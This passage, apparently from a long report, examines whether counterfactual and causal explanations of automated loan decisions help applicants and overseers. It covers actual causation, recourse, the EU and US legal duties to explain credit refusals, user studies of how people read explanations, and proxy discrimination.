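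Suppose the lender also refuses anyone with an unpaid court judgment and anyone with an income under 20, and that both rules apply to one applicant. She would still be refused if she only paid off the judgment or only raised her income. If a cause is something without which the refusal would not have happened, then neither ground caused it, which is absurd. A counterfactual search would return both changes together, which is correct as advice, but a reviewer could easily misread it as meaning that the lender refused her only because of the combination.

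Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual cause, meaning the cause of a particular event, that deals with such cases. It allows us to change other facts before testing whether a ground caused the decision. If the applicant's income had been 30, the lender would have refused her with the judgment and approved her without it. The judgment is therefore an actual cause of the refusal, provided that it meets some further conditions, which rule out far-fetched changes to the other facts. The low income qualifies in the same way. Halpern's later version requires the other factors to keep their actual values, so the two grounds together are the cause and each is a part of it. Under either version, a reviewer learns of both grounds.

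The order in which the program applies its rules can change which facts count as causes. If it checks for court judgments first and stops when it finds one, it never checks the income, and only the judgment is a cause under either version. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the program records every rule that applies or only the first. If the judgment turns out to be a clerical error, the application may still be refused because of the income, which has not yet been checked.

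### Getting accepted and becoming creditworthy

The causal graphs so far end at the lender's decision. König and colleagues add the outcome the lender is trying to predict, whether the applicant will repay. Their method, improvement-focused recourse, recommends changing only things that cause repayment, and only if the change makes repayment likely enough.

Savings may help people repay by covering a bad month, in which case our applicant would become a better risk by saving 10 more. But savings may predict repayment only because careful people tend to have them, in which case saving 10 more would get the applicant accepted without making them more likely to repay. The lender's model can be equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't show which is true.

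In one experiment, a model predicted programmers' skill from causes of skill, such as a degree, and signs of it, such as activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Methods that aimed only at acceptance recommended just improving the GitHub profile, and almost nobody who did this would have become more skilled. Improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or more experience, which takes far more effort.

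A person who improves also needs the model to notice. König and colleagues prove that if an action leads to improvement with probability γ, and the lender accepts anyone whose predicted probability of a good outcome is above t, the chance of acceptance is at least

(γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ at 95% and t at 50%, this gives 90%. A stricter lender with t at 80% could promise only 75%. The result holds only if the model's predictions remain accurate after people have acted, and the researchers show how to ensure this when the causal knowledge is correct. Their experiments assumed correct causal knowledge and used wholly or partly simulated data. They also note that gaming a model isn't always wrong, since some models perform morally questionable tasks.

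### When experts dispute the graph

The main objection to all these methods is that the causal graph is rarely known. König and colleagues concede this, as do Karimi and his co-authors in both papers. Experts may disagree about whether low income leads to missed payments or whether illness leads to both. More data of the usual kind may not help because, as Beretta explains, whenever two quantities vary together, equations in either direction can reproduce the data exactly. An experiment could decide between them, but no lender can assign incomes at random. Causal discovery programs estimate the graph from data, and *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (2024) applies this approach to credit rating. These programs need further assumptions, for example that the simpler of two possible equations is the true one.

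Karimi and colleagues reply that working without a causal graph also requires an assumption. Anyone who gives the nearest counterfactual as advice assumes that the features don't affect one another, or that people can change some features and hold the rest fixed without effort. This is a good argument against using such counterfactuals as advice, but not against using them to check how the lender's model behaves.

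When the graph is incomplete, Karimi and colleagues suggest limiting the advice to actions whose effects can be worked out from the known parts, although they leave the details to later work. If everyone agrees that nothing else in the file depends on savings, "savings of 14" remains sound advice however the experts settle their dispute about income. A range such as the 50% to 75% above also avoids claiming more than is known, but the analyst needs enough of the graph to work out the 70 approvals.

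In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies a disputed assumption to find where the advice changes. If our applicant would save 10% of any extra income instead of 20%, she would need to earn 20 more rather than 16.7. If she would save 30%, she would need to earn only 14.3 more. At 10%, earning more and saving more take equal effort, and below that saving takes less. An overseer choosing between the two therefore only needs to know whether the true percentage is above 10%.

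### What an overseer can check

An overseer can read each arrow as "if someone changed this, that would change too" and ask someone who knows the field, such as a debt adviser, whether that is true. Missing arrows need checking just as much, because leaving one out means assuming there is no direct effect. The overseer can also look for causes the graph omits, such as an illness that both lowers income and leads to missed payments. Dates can also rule out some arrows, since a raise next year can't affect whether a payment was missed last year.

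If the explanation contains advice, the overseer should check that the graph includes repayment and that an arrow, or a chain of arrows, leads from the recommended action to repayment. She can then ask the provider to remove or reverse each disputed arrow and run the program again. The advice is safer to pass on if it stays the same after these changes.

The numbers behind the arrows are harder to judge, but the lender can compare them with what happens later. If the lender expects a raise of 16.7 to add 3.3 to savings, it should find roughly that increase in its records of applicants who got such a raise and came back. A large discrepancy would be reason to distrust the equation, but agreement would support it only as an average, because the lender can't observe what any of those applicants would have saved without the raise.

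## What explanations does the law require?

An overseer can make these checks only if the lender or its software supplier has to give her what she needs. European and American law both entitle people to explanations of credit decisions, but the rules described here leave the method open, and none requires a counterfactual or a causal model. They differ mainly in who receives the explanation and what it must contain.

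### A refused phone contract

The leading European case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". People can demand this under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, when a decision that significantly affects them is based on automated processing alone.

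Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order. It had told CK her score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It claimed trade secrecy protected the rest. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that CK could not understand from this how the company had arrived at her score. That decision became final, but the company told her nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the company had already done enough.

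CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data the company had used, the formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. With some effort, anyone could work out counterfactuals from that list. To let CK check the information, the expert also wanted the company to disclose the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

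The score that Dun & Bradstreet disclosed showed that CK had very good credit standing, but its profiling had classed her as unable to pay €10 a month. This discrepancy was a good reason to check the disclosure. No counterfactual based on the disclosed score could have explained the refusal, because a person with that score had nothing to improve. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required, and the Court answered on 27 February 2025.

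### What the judges decided

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The main purpose of this right is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, so the explanation must be concise and intelligible. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough, and a company can't refuse on the grounds that its system is too complicated to explain. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used.

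In paragraph 62, the judges added that the Vienna court "could, inter alia" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation. However, the judges only allowed the Vienna court to accept such an explanation for profiling of this kind. They didn't require companies to provide one, and "inter alia" leaves room for other forms of explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on the judgment, describes this kind of information in equally cautious terms, as something that "could in particular be appropriate".

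A single counterfactual may not be enough. If our loan applicant hears only that savings of 14 would have got her approved, she doesn't learn that the lender also used her income and her missed payment. The lender would be safer listing all three features and explaining how much a change in each would have mattered. It could tell her that savings of 14 or an income of 65 would have been enough, but that a clean payment record alone would not.

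The words "actually applied" matter as much as paragraph 62. The judges held that if the real profiling differed from what the company had told CK, the company must explain the difference. The legal duty therefore includes faithfulness, so a company can't meet it with a neat explanation of a calculation it didn't use.

The judgment concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender whose managers make a real decision on each application may have no duty under this rule. The Court of Justice also only interprets the law, and it left the Vienna court to decide what Dun & Bradstreet had to do. By then, the dispute over the quality of one explanation had continued for more than five years after CK won her final decision.

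### Trade secrets and the supervisor's access

Dun & Bradstreet couldn't withhold the information simply by claiming it was secret. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because a country can't decide the result of that weighing in advance.

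Under this procedure, the authority can see more than the affected person. For example, it could compare CK's score with other customers' scores without showing her their data. Data protection authorities also have a general power under Article 58 of the GDPR to obtain all the information they need for their work, and their staff have a duty of professional secrecy. But they may lack expertise. The Vienna court thought that only an expert could determine what the company had to disclose.

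The EU's AI Act, a separate law, adds other powers of access, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has revised. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask for documents that companies or authorities have to keep under the Act. They send the request to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, which must get the documents from the company if necessary. These documents are helpful, but to test a counterfactual, an overseer needs to enter altered applications into the system itself.

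The European Commission's AI Office can order companies to explain their AI systems and give it access to them. Its officials can also enter business premises and question staff. But these powers mainly cover chatbots and other systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, and systems within very large online platforms or search engines, not a bank's own loan model.

### What the AI Act requires

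The AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or put their name on it, from deployers, who use it in their work. If a bank buys scoring software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own system is both. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness.

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider's instructions must contain the information deployers need to do this and, where applicable, describe the technical features that help to explain the output. The article gives no rights to the people affected by the output, and it doesn't prescribe a method of explanation. In practice, much will depend on the technical standards that European standards bodies are still writing.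 Once the EU has published the references to those standards, a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers should be able to understand what the system can and can't do, guard against trusting it too readily, interpret its output, and disregard or override it when necessary. For the loan model, this means that a manager needs not only the score of 1.4 but also some way of seeing how the model reached it, and the authority to approve the loan anyway. A tool that generates counterfactuals could help explain the score, but the article doesn't require one.

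Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A lender could argue that retraining its model on new data leaves the design unchanged, and so stay outside these rules for years.

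Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when a decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies to nearly all the uses in Annex III. It also covers cases in which a manager makes the final decision, because the decision only has to be based on the system's output. Our applicant might learn that the manager followed the score, and that low savings, low income and a missed payment brought it below the threshold, but she couldn't insist on being told that savings of 14 would have been enough.

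It is unclear when this right takes effect. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, and both the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirm that provisions without a new date keep their old one. Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. A deployer could reasonably argue that the article applies to nothing until then. A court might disagree, since the list of uses in Annex III already exists.

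### New rules for consumer credit

Borrowers in the EU may not need Article 86 much, because it applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right. From 20 November 2026, member states must apply a revised consumer credit directive, which will let borrowers ask for a person to step in when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness. They can then obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their view and ask the lender to review the decision.

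The GDPR already lets people ask for human intervention and contest a decision, but only when the decision is based solely on automated processing. The new right also applies when the automated assessment was only one part of the decision. The person who intervenes is an overseer in the sense used here and needs to understand the explanation as well as the borrower does, because a bank clerk who can only read out the score would be a weak safeguard.

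### Reasons for refusal in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender must give a reason such as "insufficient savings" and can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low.

The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the points an applicant gets for each feature with the average for all applicants. In the loan model, our applicant falls short by 0.8 on savings, 0.4 on income and 0.3 on missed payments, so savings would be the first reason. SHAP gives the same figures. The lender can instead compare her with applicants who only just passed. Suppose those applicants average an income of 55, savings of 8 and one missed payment. She then falls short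 by 0.6 on income and 0.4 on savings, and the missed payment no longer counts against her. Income becomes the first reason, and both notices are lawful.

A counterfactual would give her a target, which these reasons don't. But a notice that lists the missed payment could lead her to discover that it was a bank's error, whereas "savings of 14" wouldn't have drawn her attention to it. A reason statement is also a claim about what counted against her in the past, so it doesn't guarantee that saving more will get her the loan.

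The federal consumer bureau, the CFPB (2022), said in May 2022 that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, whatever algorithm they use. A law firm's account, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, adds that this applies even when a complex model prevents the lender itself from identifying the reasons accurately. In effect, lenders shouldn't use a model to refuse people credit if they can't explain its decisions.

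In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders may not tick a reason on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms if that reason doesn't accurately describe why they refused the applicant.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Withdrawing guidance doesn't change the statute or the regulation, so lenders must still give specific principal reasons. But lenders no longer have the bureau's account of how these rules apply to complex models, and applicants can no longer quote it to them. A note on the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) records that the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, soon published a paper on the "continued vitality" of the withdrawn documents.

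### Who receives what

| Rule | Who receives it | Who provides it | What it contains | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Affected person | Organisation using the data | Procedure and principles actually applied | Already applies |
| GDPR, Article 58 | Data protection authority | Organisation using the data | All information the authority needs | Already applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployer | Provider | Information for interpreting the output | December 2027 or August 2028 |
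| AI Act, Article 14 | Person overseeing the system | Mainly the provider, through the design | Means to understand and override the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person | Deployer | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | August 2026, perhaps without effect until December 2027 |
| Consumer credit directive | Borrower | Lender | Explanation of the credit assessment, and review by a person | 20 November 2026 |
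| Regulation B | Refused applicant | Lender | Specific principal reasons | Already applies |

### Correct but misleading explanations

A company could satisfy many of these duties on paper and still give the reader a false impression. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give an example in which the counterfactual is formally correct. A bank refuses a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, and suggests that she raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn a little more, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being two years older won't matter. In the loan model used here, more savings can never turn an approval into a refusal. But a more complex model might approve her at exactly $14,000 and refuse her at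 $15,000, or at age 34. Günther and colleagues accept that a bank is unlikely to use such an odd model, but the applicant can't tell from the explanation whether it does.

The same thing can happen to a deployer who relies on information from a provider. In another of their examples, a doctor looks at a chart of SHAP values for patients similar to her own. The values for age are higher for older patients, so she would probably conclude that the model predicts a higher risk of heart disease as age increases. But for her patient, the model predicts a lower risk at a higher age. The chart is accurate, but it shows only the share of the prediction assigned to age, and a change in age can also alter the shares assigned to other features.

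One proposed remedy is an explanation card, a short text that states which conclusions the reader may draw. An example card for a model trained on German credit data advises an applicant without savings to put aside 100 marks. It adds that any larger amount would also work, provided that she doesn't open a checking account in the meantime. Her housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. An ordinary counterfactual would have left out the warning about the checking account, and a reviewer would want to ask about that.

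Günther and colleagues suggest that providers could supply such cards under Article 13, and that deployers could use them to write the explanations due under Article 86. The provider would then be responsible for stating the limits of an explanation, so readers would not be expected to know them already. This is a sensible division of labour, but it is still only a proposal. Its supporters have not yet tested whether people who read the cards draw fewer wrong conclusions, and a provider may have to state on a card that an explanation is useless.

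A counterfactual that misleads the applicant about the decision arguably fails the legal test even if it is correct, because the Court of Justice tied the right to an explanation to its purpose. But the applicant would have to notice that she had been misled. CK could tell that something was wrong because the phone operator had refused her despite a very good score, whereas an applicant given a plausible figure for savings would have no such clue. An authority with access to the model could discover the problem by entering slightly different figures and seeing whether the answer changes.

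## Do people without technical training understand these explanations?

The Court of Justice requires explanations to be intelligible, but only experiments can show whether people understand them, and few developers have run any. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21% of which tested them with users.

Researchers who test explanations on people may ask how helpful they find an explanation, or measure how well they then predict the model's decisions or make their own. These measures often give different results. A manager could find the explanation "savings of 14 would have been enough" very helpful and still misjudge what the model will do with the next application.

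### Counterfactuals and reason statements compared

Warren and colleagues tested counterfactual and causal explanations on 127 online volunteers. The volunteers used SafeLimit, a simulated app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app bases its prediction on the person's weight and gender, the units drunk, the time spent drinking and whether the person's stomach was full.

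In the first half of the experiment, the volunteers guessed the app's verdict on 40 people and saw the correct answer after each guess. With each answer, one group read a counterfactual, such as "John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 5." Another group read a reason statement, such as "John was over the limit because he drank 5 units." A control group read only that he was over the limit. In the second half, everyone guessed the verdicts on 40 new people, without answers or explanations.

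Over both halves, the counterfactual group guessed correctly 63.6% of the time, the reason group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Random guesses of "over" or "under" would have been right half the time. Only the gap between the counterfactual group and the control group was statistically significant, and it amounted to fewer than two extra correct answers out of 40.

The groups differed much more in their opinions than in their guesses. On a satisfaction scale from 8 to 40, the counterfactual group averaged 27.8 and the reason group 22.8. On a similar scale for trust, the averages were 26.2 and 20.2. These gaps are 0.76 and 0.88 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large. The control group scored between the other two on both scales, so people who read reasons were, if anything, less satisfied than people who got no explanation.

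Warren and colleagues suggest this was because the reason statements gave the volunteers no new information. They could already see that John had drunk 5 units, whereas the counterfactual gave them a second figure to compare it with. A lender's "refused because savings were low" at least adds that savings of 4 count as low, so applicants might like it better than the volunteers liked these reasons.

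People also guessed better when asked to consider gender or a full stomach than weight, units or time. They improved from the first half to the second only on gender and stomach, whichever explanation they had read. The researchers suspect that the number of possible values explains the difference, since drinking time took 60 values in the cases and gender only two.

Income and savings are therefore likely to be among the harder features to understand. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to understand that a credit score must go from bad to good than from 3.4 to 4.6. But an applicant told only to reach "good" would not know what score to aim for unless the lender also said where "good" begins.

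### Predicting the app and deciding for oneself

Four later experiments, with 720 online volunteers in all, compared the two kinds of explanation again. Some volunteers used SafeLimit, and others used an invented app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The chemical app used the same figures and logic but gave the features unfamiliar names such as "PNEC rating". This time, the counterfactuals contained no target figures. For example, one explanation was that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more.

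Every participant rated 16 explanations for helpfulness and then judged 16 new cases. In two experiments they predicted the app's decision, and in the other two they imagined the case was their own and said whether they would drive or handle the chemical. The researchers also ran each task with an app whose decisions and explanations were all wrong.

| Task | Volunteers | Which explanations did people find more helpful? | Which led to more answers that matched the app's? |
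|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a correct app | 177 | Counterfactuals | No significant difference |
| Decide for oneself after seeing a correct app | 173 | No significant difference | Counterfactuals |
| Predict a wrong app | 184 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Decide for oneself after seeing a wrong app | 186 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

People who predicted the correct app's decisions preferred counterfactual explanations but learned no more from them. *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems* (Byrne, 2024) also concludes that people's preferences don't fully match the accuracy of their predictions.

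Reading counterfactuals helped people decide for themselves, but the type of explanation accounted for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy. Counterfactuals helped only in new cases where the person was under the limit or the chemical was safe. In the other cases, people were more accurate after reading reason statements. The researchers think people pay most attention to explanations that mention the bad outcome, which reason statements do when things have gone badly and counterfactuals do when they have gone well. If they are right, a plain reason may suit a refused loan applicant better than a counterfactual, although one experiment on driving and chemicals is weak evidence about loans.

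Familiarity with the subject mattered more than the type of explanation. When the app was correct, people predicted 66% of its verdicts on drivers but only 56% of those on chemicals. When it was wrong, people who judged drivers relied on what they already knew. They matched the app's verdicts less than half the time and rated its explanations as unhelpful. People who judged chemicals had no such knowledge and matched the wrong verdicts slightly more than half the time. A manager who knows lending well is like the people who judged drivers, as long as she knows what each feature in the model means.

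People can feel that they understand a system when they don't. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people used an app that recommended insulin doses. Those who read rules contrasting the recommendation with an alternative reported understanding the app better than people given no explanation, but they predicted its advice no better and tended to follow it even when it was incorrect. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) add in *Let's go to the Alien Zoo* that, in the same experiment, how understandable people rated the app didn't correlate with any measure of their performance. An employer therefore can't ask reviewers whether they understand a model and rely on the answer.

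### Learning by trial and error

In the SafeLimit experiments, people studied cases that someone else had chosen. Kuhl and colleagues instead designed a game in which players learn by acting. Players run a zoo for aliens without knowing which plants the aliens need. In each round they choose a combination of plants, and a model uses that choice to determine whether the pack grows or shrinks. Some players also receive counterfactuals showing how a different choice would have given a better result.

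Players who received counterfactuals performed better than players who received no explanation, and rated the system as more usable. These results show that counterfactuals can help complete beginners who are able to try out the advice and see what happens. Few loan applicants get that chance, because they may have to wait months before they can apply again. The game didn't include reason statements, so it doesn't show whether counterfactuals work better than reason statements.

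*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) describes a second experiment with the same game, which compared the nearest counterfactuals with plausible ones. Players learned more from the nearest. This result counts against methods such as FACE, which accept a larger change in return for a more realistic case. One possible reason is that a small change shows more precisely where good combinations begin. But players have no idea what a realistic alien diet looks like, so plausibility could hardly have helped them. The result may therefore not apply to an applicant, who knows that few people on her salary have savings of 14.

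In the game, the plants determine how the aliens fare. But most AI systems capture only associations in their data, while people regularly use counterfactuals to talk about causes (Tešić and Hahn, 2022). So someone who reads "with savings of 14 you would have been approved" could easily conclude that savings make people repay their loans, although the statement is only about the model.

### Which suggestions people prefer

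Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden, in *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked people whether they preferred counterfactuals from the original search by Wachter and colleagues or from CARE, a newer program. CARE looks for counterfactuals that resemble real cases, changes related features together, and lets the user rule out some changes. The researchers showed 135 people explanations of a model's prediction that a stranger would fail a course or earn less than $50,000 a year, and 113 preferred CARE.

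The comparison favoured CARE because everyone saw its explanations first and it made five suggestions, while the original search made one. For the course, people rated CARE higher on every question, including how realistic the advice was and how much sense it made. For income, they significantly preferred CARE only for the number and variety of its suggestions.

Spreitzer and colleagues think age may explain the difference. The original search often changed only a person's age. It made students younger, which is impossible, but made earners older, which happens without effort. People seem to have accepted growing older as advice, although Charlie can only wait for it to happen.

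About half the participants said they were familiar with machine learning. They answered almost exactly as the others did, differing significantly on only one of 15 questions, where they found it more realistic for Charlie to act on the original method's suggestion. Non-specialists may therefore judge explanations much as specialists do, but the experiment only collected opinions, and many participants were probably highly educated.

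Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether people prefer the nearest counterfactual. In a first study, 20 online workers compared pairs of suggestions for getting a loan and chose the nearer one in about 64% of cases. They disagreed about which changes were hard. One worker would rather move from a private employer to a government job than ask for a smaller loan.

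The researchers then interviewed 41 people twice, for about an hour each time. In the first interview, the participants imagined 25 loan refusals and chose between two ways of getting approved. From these choices, the researchers estimated how hard each person found it to change each feature. They used the results as personal weights in the distance measure:

weighted distance = Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

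Here wᵢ is the difficulty of changing feature i for that person, and rangeᵢ is the spread of the feature's values. In the second interview, each person chose between the suggestion nearest by the ordinary measure and one nearer by their own weights. They chose the personalized one 80% of the time.

Such weights can reverse the advice to our loan applicant. By the earlier measure, 10 more in savings is a distance of 2.0 and 25 more in income is a distance of 2.5. If she finds saving one and a half times as hard as that measure assumes, the distance for savings rises to 3.0, and the higher income becomes the better suggestion.

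People also had limits beyond which they rejected a suggestion altogether. One participant said that an income rise of more than 20% would mean finding a new job. By that standard, our applicant, who earns 40, would reject an income of 65. People chose round figures about as often as exact ones, and one explained that they wanted "better numbers rather than nicer looking numbers".

Choudhury and colleagues combined the weights and the limits into a model of how people choose. It predicted 27 of 32 choices, but these came from the same interviews the model was based on, so it may be less accurate for other people. The researchers recruited participants through student mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, and none had to carry out the changes they chose. A case reviewer looking for errors in the file would probably choose differently.

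### When people want a reason instead

Preferences also depend on the situation. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed 17 of their personal contacts six confusing scenes in automated homes and offices, such as a speaker that was on when it should have been off. For each scene, participants ranked a statement of the reason, a counterfactual and no explanation in order of preference.

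People preferred reasons when time was short, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change something and the explanation told them how. They had no overall preference between the two. On a five-point scale, they rated the language of the reasons 4.2 and the language of the counterfactuals 2.9, but they rated the content about equally, at 3.5 for reasons and 3.7 for counterfactuals.

The program that wrote the sentences may partly explain the low score for language. In one counterfactual, the blinds would have come down completely "if the plant lights were not off", where a person would have written "if the plant lights had been on". With only 17 participants and no tests of statistical significance, these results are only suggestive. But they fit the different needs of a manager with a queue of files, who may want only the main reason, and an applicant who wants to know what to do next.

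### Do people reject more wrong recommendations?

An overseer has to reject the model's mistakes and accept its correct decisions. An explanation that makes her trust every recommendation more would make her worse at rejecting the mistakes.

In Lee and Chew's *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (2023), seven therapists and ten laypeople judged how well stroke survivors moved. An AI system gave its own assessment and explained it either by highlighting the most important features or by describing counterfactuals. Both groups relied too much on the system when it was wrong, but 21% less with counterfactuals than with highlighted features.

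The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. With highlighted features, wrong advice lowered laypeople's scores by 18.0 points and therapists' by 8.6. With counterfactuals, the drops were 14.0 and 2.8 points. Counterfactuals thus reduced the drop by about two thirds for therapists but by less than a quarter for laypeople. They seem to help most when the reader knows enough to notice that something is wrong. However, the result for therapists is based on only seven people.

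Experiments on other kinds of explanation give reason for caution. Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with advice from an AI system. Explanations made the advice more persuasive whether it was right or wrong, so they raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong.

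If such a system is right nine times out of ten, explanations would raise overall accuracy by 0.9 × 4.3 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about 3.4 points. A hospital that looked only at the average would call the explanations a success, even though its staff were now worse at catching the system's mistakes. Anyone who tests explanations for overseers should therefore report results for correct and wrong recommendations separately.

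MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a similar problem in diagnosing skin disease. Non-experts became more accurate with AI assistance, but largely because they deferred to the system. They trusted a language model's explanations whether right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Incorrect assistance did not mislead the clinicians.

The form of a counterfactual may also affect how much people rely on a system. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compares ordinary counterfactuals, which give a single value, with versions that give a range. In the loan model, "savings of 14" would become "savings of 14 or more", which makes clear that saving more than 14 would also be enough. The researchers measured trust by whether people relied on the system, rather than by what they said about it. Only the ranges significantly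 increased reliance compared with no explanation, and the effect disappeared when key features were hidden from participants. Greater reliance is an improvement only if the system is reliable.

How often an explanation appears can also matter. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports on counter-explanations, which are meant to stop people from trusting a system too much. Showing them only to users whose trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Showing them all the time helped less, and in one setting users did worse than with no counter-explanations. The researchers suggest that people look less closely at something they always see. If a lender attaches a counterfactual to every file, its managers may soon stop reading them.

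### From volunteers to overseers

None of these experiments set out to recruit managers, loan officers, caseworkers or regulators. The therapists and clinicians come closest, since they judged the kinds of cases they knew from work. The medical results suggest that expertise offers some protection against wrong advice. A therapist can watch a patient move and form her own opinion before she looks at the system's advice. Expertise may protect a loan officer less, because she can't see whether an applicant will repay and may wait years to find out.

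The tasks differ too. Most of the volunteers had to predict a model's decisions or choose for themselves, whereas a manager has to decide whether the model is right about someone else. Predicting the model's decisions helps her see whether correcting an error in the file would change the outcome, but she could predict every decision and still not know which are mistakes.

Regulators' work differs even more from what the volunteers in these experiments did. The volunteers saw explanations of individual decisions and answered questions about individual cases, but they did not have to judge whether a lender's practice as a whole was lawful.

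Working conditions could change the results in either direction. Volunteers in the first SafeLimit experiment spent about 28 minutes on 80 cases and received £2.61. A case reviewer has to answer for her decisions, which may make her read more carefully or follow the model because that is easier to defend. She will also see far more explanations than any volunteer did.

A lender could test which of these effects is stronger among its own reviewers by showing them 40 old files with explanations, then asking them to judge 40 more, including some that the model is known to have got wrong. The test could show that reviewers approve of the explanations but miss the errors, which a satisfaction survey would not reveal.

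## Can an overseer find wrong or discriminatory decisions with them?

"With savings of 14 you would have been approved" shows what the lender's rule would decide in one case. An overseer can't tell from it whether the rule is good or whether this applicant would have repaid.

A reviewer can sometimes find a fault just by comparing the rule with something she already knows. If a counterfactual shows that the applicant would have got the loan with savings of 14, and her bank statement shows that she had 14, the lender must have used a false record. If it shows that the applicant would have got the loan had she applied on a Tuesday, the reviewer can ask how the weekday relates to repayment. She can also spot an absurd threshold, such as required savings of 140 for a loan of 5.

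A wrong prediction made from correct data is much harder to find. Two loan applicants might both have an income of 40, savings of 4 and one missed payment, though only one would repay the loan. If the lender refuses both, it is wrong about the one who would have repaid. Both receive the same explanation, because the program computes it from the model and the recorded data, which are identical for both.

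SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that three researchers in Germany similarly concluded that the most popular explanation methods, by their mathematical nature, cannot tell a person whether a decision was wrong. The example of the twins supports this for counterfactuals and also for SHAP, because SHAP adds only data about other applicants, which are the same for both twins. A better formula wouldn't help, because the missing fact is whether this person would repay.

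But the claim is true only if the reader has nothing besides the explanation and "wrong" means that the prediction was mistaken. A reader who also has a bank statement can still discover a false record. A decision can also be wrong because the lender based it on something it had no right to consider, and then the model's rule is the evidence an overseer needs.

### Changing only the protected trait

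The flip test is the simplest way to check whether a decision was based on a protected trait such as sex or ethnicity. The overseer changes only that trait in an application and runs the model again. If the decision changes, the model used the trait directly. Researchers test language models similarly, by swapping names that suggest a person's sex or ethnicity.

A model can pass this test and still discriminate. Suppose the lender deducts 0.5 from the score of anyone living in the city's northern district, where most members of an ethnic minority live. One minority applicant there has an income of 45, savings of 10 and no missed payments. She would score 2.8 elsewhere, but in the north she scores 2.3 and the lender refuses her. Changing her ethnicity wouldn't change the decision, because the model doesn't use ethnicity. The district is a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected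 trait.

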